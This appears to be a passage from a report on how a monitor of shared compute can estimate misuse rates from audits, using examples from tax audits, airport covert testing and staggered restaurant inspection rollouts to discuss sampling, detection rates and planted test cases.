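A monitor that audits mostly suspects cannot treat its findings as a random sample. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested ways to address this problem on American tax records from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random audits, but the resulting estimates of average underpayment were off by 16.4%. Making 10% of the audits random cut the error to 6.1% and still recovered $41.3 million.

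Henderson and colleagues also gave riskier returns a higher chance of selection and weighted each finding by the inverse of that chance. This recovered $41.5 million with an average error of 0.4%, but individual estimates varied about twice as much as those from a fully random sample.

In the alarm-led design, for example, each of the ten random audits stands for 8.5 companies. Suppose the monitor finds two breaches among the companies with alarms. If it finds none in the random audits, it estimates that 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 companies in 100 misuse compute. If it finds one, the estimate rises to (2 + 8.5) ÷ 0.8, or about 13. The monitor would need to pool several years of audits before relying on either figure.

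### Finding out what audits miss

All these estimates depend on audit accuracy, which tax authorities have found hard to measure. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) describes how the UK tax authority scales up what its random audits find to allow for what they miss. Its central multipliers ranged from 1.26 to 1.908, meaning that audits found between 79% and 52% of the missing tax. Its upper estimate for business taxpayers was 3.075, which would mean that audits found about a third. In the US, the same kind of adjustment raised estimated under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. If audits of shared compute also found only 52% of misuse, four breaches in 100 audits would imply a true rate of nearly 8%.

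The American figure comes from detection controlled estimation, a method the economist Jonathan Feinstein named in his 1990 paper of that title. It compares auditors who handle similar cases and estimates what each would have found if they were as good as the best auditor. The IRS generally needs at least 15 comparable cases for each auditor. HMRC tried the method and gave up because it had too few cases. A monitor that runs 25 audits a year would not have enough for even two auditors.

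The method also misses whatever the best auditor misses. GAO reports that in an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the usual examiners looked at the same returns and generally identified different potential problems. HMRC settled on asking panels of experienced auditors how much they thought audits missed. This is practical for a small monitor, but the estimate depends on who sits on the panel.

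A compute provider can test its auditors by planting breaches, which a tax authority mostly cannot do. It can ask a cooperating organisation to run some unapproved work under a plausible label, then see whether auditors who don't know about the arrangement find it. If they find 32 of 40 planted cases, their detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval of 64% to 91%. If 100 random audits then find four breaches, the estimated breach rate varies only from 4.4% to 6.2% across that interval, so the size of the random sample matters more than the uncertainty in the detection rate.

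Forty extra audits would cost $800,000, more than the monitor's whole annual budget in the running case. A cheaper method is to add one planted job, with the company's consent, to the sample in each of the 25 audits the monitor already conducts. This measures how often an auditor recognises a single misused job, and the monitor can use that rate to calculate the accuracy of an audit. It does not measure how well auditors perform when a company gives the same false explanation for every job.

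Planted cases measure detection only for the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to plant. For example, Kimpson's perfect score on 188 hidden episodes of training is strong evidence of a detection rate above 98% for similar episodes, but not that work done for the wrong client would be detected as often.

Someone other than the auditors should run the tests, because a monitor that sets its own tests has a reason to make them easy. Airport screening carries a similar risk. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) describes how undercover inspectors from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) try to carry threat objects through American airport checkpoints. In 2016, GAO found that some airports had not reported test results and that TSA considered the pass rates from one of its programmes unreliable. Those rates were probably higher than screeners' true performance, according to HSToday,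 and TSA hired a contractor to validate the tests independently.

### Introducing a new check in stages

Even a reliable fall in misuse may have nothing to do with enforcement. If the market price of chips drops from $3 an hour to $2, for example, a company gains less from diverting 200,000 hours. To separate the effect of a new check from that of a price change, a provider can divide its users into groups and introduce the check to each group at a different time, in random order. A price change affects all the groups at once, so comparing groups that have the check with those still waiting gives better evidence of its effect than the overall fall in misuse.

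Florida did something similar with restaurant inspections early in 2004, when it gave inspectors handheld computers that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Seven districts started using the devices on different dates over nine weeks. Jin and Lee (2014), in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance*, reasoned that a restaurant could not have prepared for the first inspection with the device, so they attributed the 11.3% jump in recorded violations at that visit to better detection. Each later use of the device lowered recorded violations by 5.4%, presumably because restaurants cleaned up.

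That second figure is an upper limit on the improvement, because inspectors who expect cleaner kitchens may look less carefully. But Jin and Lee also found that use of the device was associated with fewer outbreaks of food poisoning, a measure that does not depend on inspectors' records. Comparing inspections with and without the device would have shown more violations with it, and the state might have concluded that the device had failed.

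A provider could copy this by using a better audit method once without warning, to measure how much more misuse it detects, and then announcing it to deter misuse. The provider should measure misuse with the same kind of random audit in both the group with the new check and the group still waiting for it. Otherwise, the group with the new check may appear to have more misuse just because its auditors find more.

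The method needs many users. A provider would need about 1,100 random audits in each of two groups, costing over $22 million per group, to have an 80% chance of showing that misuse had halved from 5% to 2.5%. The method is therefore practical only for a large provider with a much cheaper way to measure misuse, such as a brief review of single jobs. The provider should also put affiliated companies in the same group, or a company could move its commercial work to an affiliate that is still waiting for the new check.
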